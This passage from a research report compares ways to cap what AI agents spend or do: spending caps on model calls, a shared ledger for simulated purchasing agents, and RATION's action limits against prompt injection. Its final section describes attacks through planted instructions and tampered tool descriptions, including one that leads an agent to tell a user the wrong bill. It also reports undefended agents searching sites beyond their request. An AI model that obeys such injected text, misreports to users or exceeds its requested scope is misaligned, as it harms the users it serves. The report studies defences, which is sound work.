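| An agent hands work to several others, which multiplies the cost | 11 |
| The software ignores a setting, such as a limit on retries | 6 |
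| Images or other media inflate the input | 6 |

These counts are rough, because one incident can have several causes and the two readers agreed only moderately on which was the main one. Khan also chose projects partly because their users had reported overruns. The catalogue therefore shows that the problem recurs across projects but not how common it is. Developers often fixed the fault within days, but Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it.

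### When a spending cap holds

Khan also tested a cap on an agent's spending on model calls. Like the gate in the last section, it reserves an upper bound on each call's cost and refuses the call if that amount exceeds the remaining budget. After the call, it returns the unused part to the budget.

On a task that made the agent retry repeatedly, five existing tools allowed overspending in all 30 runs, while Khan's cap never did. Some tools limited the number of steps, which is a poor guide to cost. Others tracked spending but checked it only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. The 30 runs were nearly identical, but the cap also held in 160 other runs that varied more.

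Apart from a technical limit on the size of the numbers, the guarantee has four conditions:

- The estimate covers all the input that the provider (the company running the model) bills for.
- The provider bills for no more output than the agent's limit allows.
- The provider reports its charges truthfully.
- Prices don't rise during the session.

The second condition fails for reasoning models, which produce hidden reasoning before they answer. Khan notes that this reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and that providers charge for it even though the output limit doesn't cover it. For these models, the operator should rely first on the provider's limit on reasoning.

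To test the third condition, Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a provider that reported half of the true cost, and 67% of them overspent. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, every session overspent, by an average of 138% of the cap. Comparing the ledger with the real bill every three calls cut the average overrun to 23%.

Agents that check a shared budget at the same moment can exceed it. In Khan's test, three agents shared 60 units and each made a call that used 23. Without a lock on the balance, they used 69 units in every run. Locking the balance while reserving units for each call prevented this. Khan's main version uses a programming language that rejects the faulty code before it can run, but an ordinary counter with a correct lock stayed within the limit just as well.

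*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that lost messages can also make agents overspend a shared budget. If the software refunds a charge because its confirmation was lost, another agent can spend the refund before the original charge goes through. Zhu and Wang's ledger keeps uncertain charges in place, and spending stayed within the limit in tests with crashes, repeated messages and broken connections. But when agents lose contact with each other, each can spend only the share set aside for it in advance, even if another agent's share is unused.

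Safe estimates also reserve more of the cap than the agent spends. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, although the median was 2.5 times. In one trial with a five-cent cap, the agent completed 22 of 40 tasks, spent about four cents and had to refuse the rest. Exact counting removes nearly all of the excess but adds one to two seconds to each call.

### Fifty simulated buyers

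A charge for purchases is harder to set because the company may recover some of the money. Mohammadi simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents over one trading day. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000 and has a limit on how often it orders. The company will tolerate combined losses of up to $250,000, and on average it recovers 75% of an order's value.

The simulated agents place orders at random, about 25 a day in total, and are not language models. At one point, a price alert makes every agent 100 times as likely to order. This lasts for a twentieth of the day and adds about 125 orders.

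The shared ledger counts 52% of each order's value toward a running total, which is enough to cover the loss 95% of the time. It blocks any order that would take the total above $250,000. The table shows average losses as a multiple of the loss the company tolerates.

| Number of agents | Individual limits only | With the shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 1 | about 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
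| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

The fifty agents exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs with individual limits alone, but never did so with the ledger. Losses under the ledger stay near 0.48 of the tolerance because the charge is 52% of an order's value and the average loss is 25%, so when the ledger is full, losses are about 25/52 of the tolerance.

The figure of 48 mostly reflects the number of agents, since a thousand agents buy about twenty times as much as fifty while the tolerance stays at $250,000. A company could instead divide the budget equally among fifty agents, but each would get $5,000 in charges, enough for an order of about $9,600, and the typical order is $15,000. A shared ledger lets agents that need to buy use the part of the budget that others don't.

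The ledger also limits how much an attacker who controls some of the agents can move by splitting a large transfer into small ones. All of a $1.5 million transfer got past the individual limits, but only $459,000 got past the ledger, however small the pieces. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced that amount to $200,000.

Mohammadi also tried a cut-off that stops all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance, so it acts only after the agents have committed the money. When the company learned of losses immediately, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When the delay was as long as the burst of orders, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as bad as having no shared limit.

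### Resets and wrong charges

When a budget resets each period, a buyer who is willing to wait can use several allowances. When Mohammadi spread a buying campaign over three periods, 72% of it went through. Carrying unused budget forward, which Britain declined to do with its carbon surplus, could have let even more through.

Mohammadi tested a single total for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, and found that it either halted work or made no difference. Ordinary orders use about 85% of each period's budget, so they alone would exhaust such a total before the end of the second period. A total big enough for ordinary business would probably also leave room for much of the campaign. A long-term cap works best when normal activity uses only a small part of it.

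The next table shows how often the losses exceeded the tolerance when something about the ledger or its charges was wrong.

| Condition | Runs over the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges, budget equal to the tolerance | 0% |
| Budget doubled | 33% |
| Charges halved | 32% |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the burst | 59% |
| The same fall, with charges corrected after a short delay | 39% |
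| Attackers pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |

Doubling the budget has almost the same effect as halving the charges, because either change lets the agents place twice as many orders. Average losses are then about 96% of the tolerance, and a third of the runs exceed it by chance.

Correlated losses are harder to prevent. If many agents buy for the same reason at the same time, the company may find it harder to recover its money on all the orders. In the simulation, the average loss on an order in the burst rose to 75% of its value, above the 52% charge. Raising the charge helped only if the company noticed the burst almost at once. When it noticed a tenth of the way through, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and noticing a fifth of the way through was no better than never noticing. The ledger has room for only about 14% of the burst, so it has probably filled up by then.

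When charges were set at four times the correct level, the agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. Staff would notice these blocked orders, but they would have no warning that charges were too low until losses occurred. It is therefore safer to start with high charges and lower them as evidence comes in.

To check whether agents act alike, Mohammadi examined 38,452 records of AI agents working on two public sets of test tasks. When agents doing different jobs met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. This supports the assumption that a shared trigger can set off many agents at once. It doesn't show that their losses also become harder to recover, the effect that caused the overruns in 59% of runs.

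All these results depend on artificial prices. Mohammadi drew the losses from a known probability distribution and used the same distribution to calculate the correct charge. A simulation like this can show that individual limits don't add up to a joint limit, and how a ledger fails when its charges are wrong by a given amount. But we would need other evidence to know how accurately a real company would set its charges, or how often its agents would all buy at once. The multiples of 2.4 and 48 would also change if the simulation assumed different demand.

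### The work a budget blocks

With a budget equal to the tolerance, Mohammadi's ledger allowed every ordinary order before the price alert, then blocked 86% of the burst. Once the budget was used up, later orders had to wait for the next period, including ordinary ones unrelated to the alert.

Three changes recovered some of this work:

- **Sub-budgets.** When one group of agents misbehaved and used up the shared budget, another group could complete only 48% of its work. Giving groups their own limits within the total, at 60% of the budget, raised this to 89%.
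- **Audited exceptions.** An authority that could approve up to 50 extra orders per period restored 93% of the work after the burst. This added $75,000 in separately recorded losses.
- **Charges by type.** Charging less for refundable orders than for final ones let agents place 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value, with the same safety. The gain fell to 1.2 times when the types of order were more alike.

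The exceptions add 30% of the original tolerance, so a company that expects to use them should account for them when setting the budget. Mohammadi notes that the simulation probably overstates the lost work because it never returns charges to the budget when an agent cancels or reverses an order.

### Counting calls during an attack

An attacker can plant instructions in the web pages and files an agent reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether limits on what an agent does during a task can reduce the damage. Its agents ran on real language models, unlike Mohammadi's buyers.

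Some of RATION's rules come from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to send a report to one address in at most two messages, the program blocks a third message or any message to another address. It also blocks tools that agents haven't used on similar tasks.

Other rules use running totals. The program counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the tokens the agent uses. It sets a threshold for each count at the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks. An agent that crosses a threshold has to reconsider its next action, but it may propose the same action again.

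Each intervention raises the threshold by half, so the threshold isn't a hard cap. A threshold of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, and an agent could reach 1,000 calls after only ten interventions. The counts also restart with each task, so they don't limit what the agent does over its lifetime.

On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 16.5% of cases with RATION and 38.7% without it. Agents under attack completed 69.1% of users' tasks with RATION, compared with 65.7% without it. When there was no attack, they completed about 80% either way. Another defence, which restricted agents to a fixed set of tools, cut successful attacks to 11.2%, but its agents completed only 27.3% of tasks under attack.

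On the other three benchmarks, RATION cut successful attacks to 1.4% or less. Du and colleagues ran those tests on GPT-4.1, an older model, partly because the newer GPT-5.4 already resisted nearly all the attacks on two of the benchmarks without any defence. The DTap result, which used GPT-5.4, is therefore more informative about newer models.

Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on the telecoms part of DTap and on another benchmark, AgentDyn.

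| Controls in place | DTap (telecoms) | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also totals from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also a list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Limits on single actions accounted for most of the attacks stopped. Hard caps on the totals for one task, taken from the request, more than halved the remaining attacks on AgentDyn. The softer thresholds also stopped some attacks there, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecoms tasks, they stopped no further attacks. These results depend on the order of the controls, because each could stop only the attacks that had got past the earlier ones.

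Counting an agent's actions can't detect an attack that needs no extra actions. When Du and colleagues let attackers study RATION and refine their attempts, the success rate on the telecoms tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All the successes came from tampering with the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trustworthy. In one attack, the agent looked up a bill correctly and then told the user the wrong amount. Restoring the original descriptions cut the success rate to 1.2%.

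Thresholds also depend on good records of past work. When Du and colleagues used artificial tasks in place of those records, the share of ordinary tasks completed on one benchmark fell from 80% to 48%.

Running totals may be more useful against an agent that keeps trying when it can't complete its task. In twelve web tasks where the requested page was missing, undefended agents did something unsafe in ten, mostly by searching parts of a site that nobody had asked them to search. With RATION, they did nothing unsafe. Du and colleagues credit the running totals, but they tested the totals together with the other rules and on only a few tasks.
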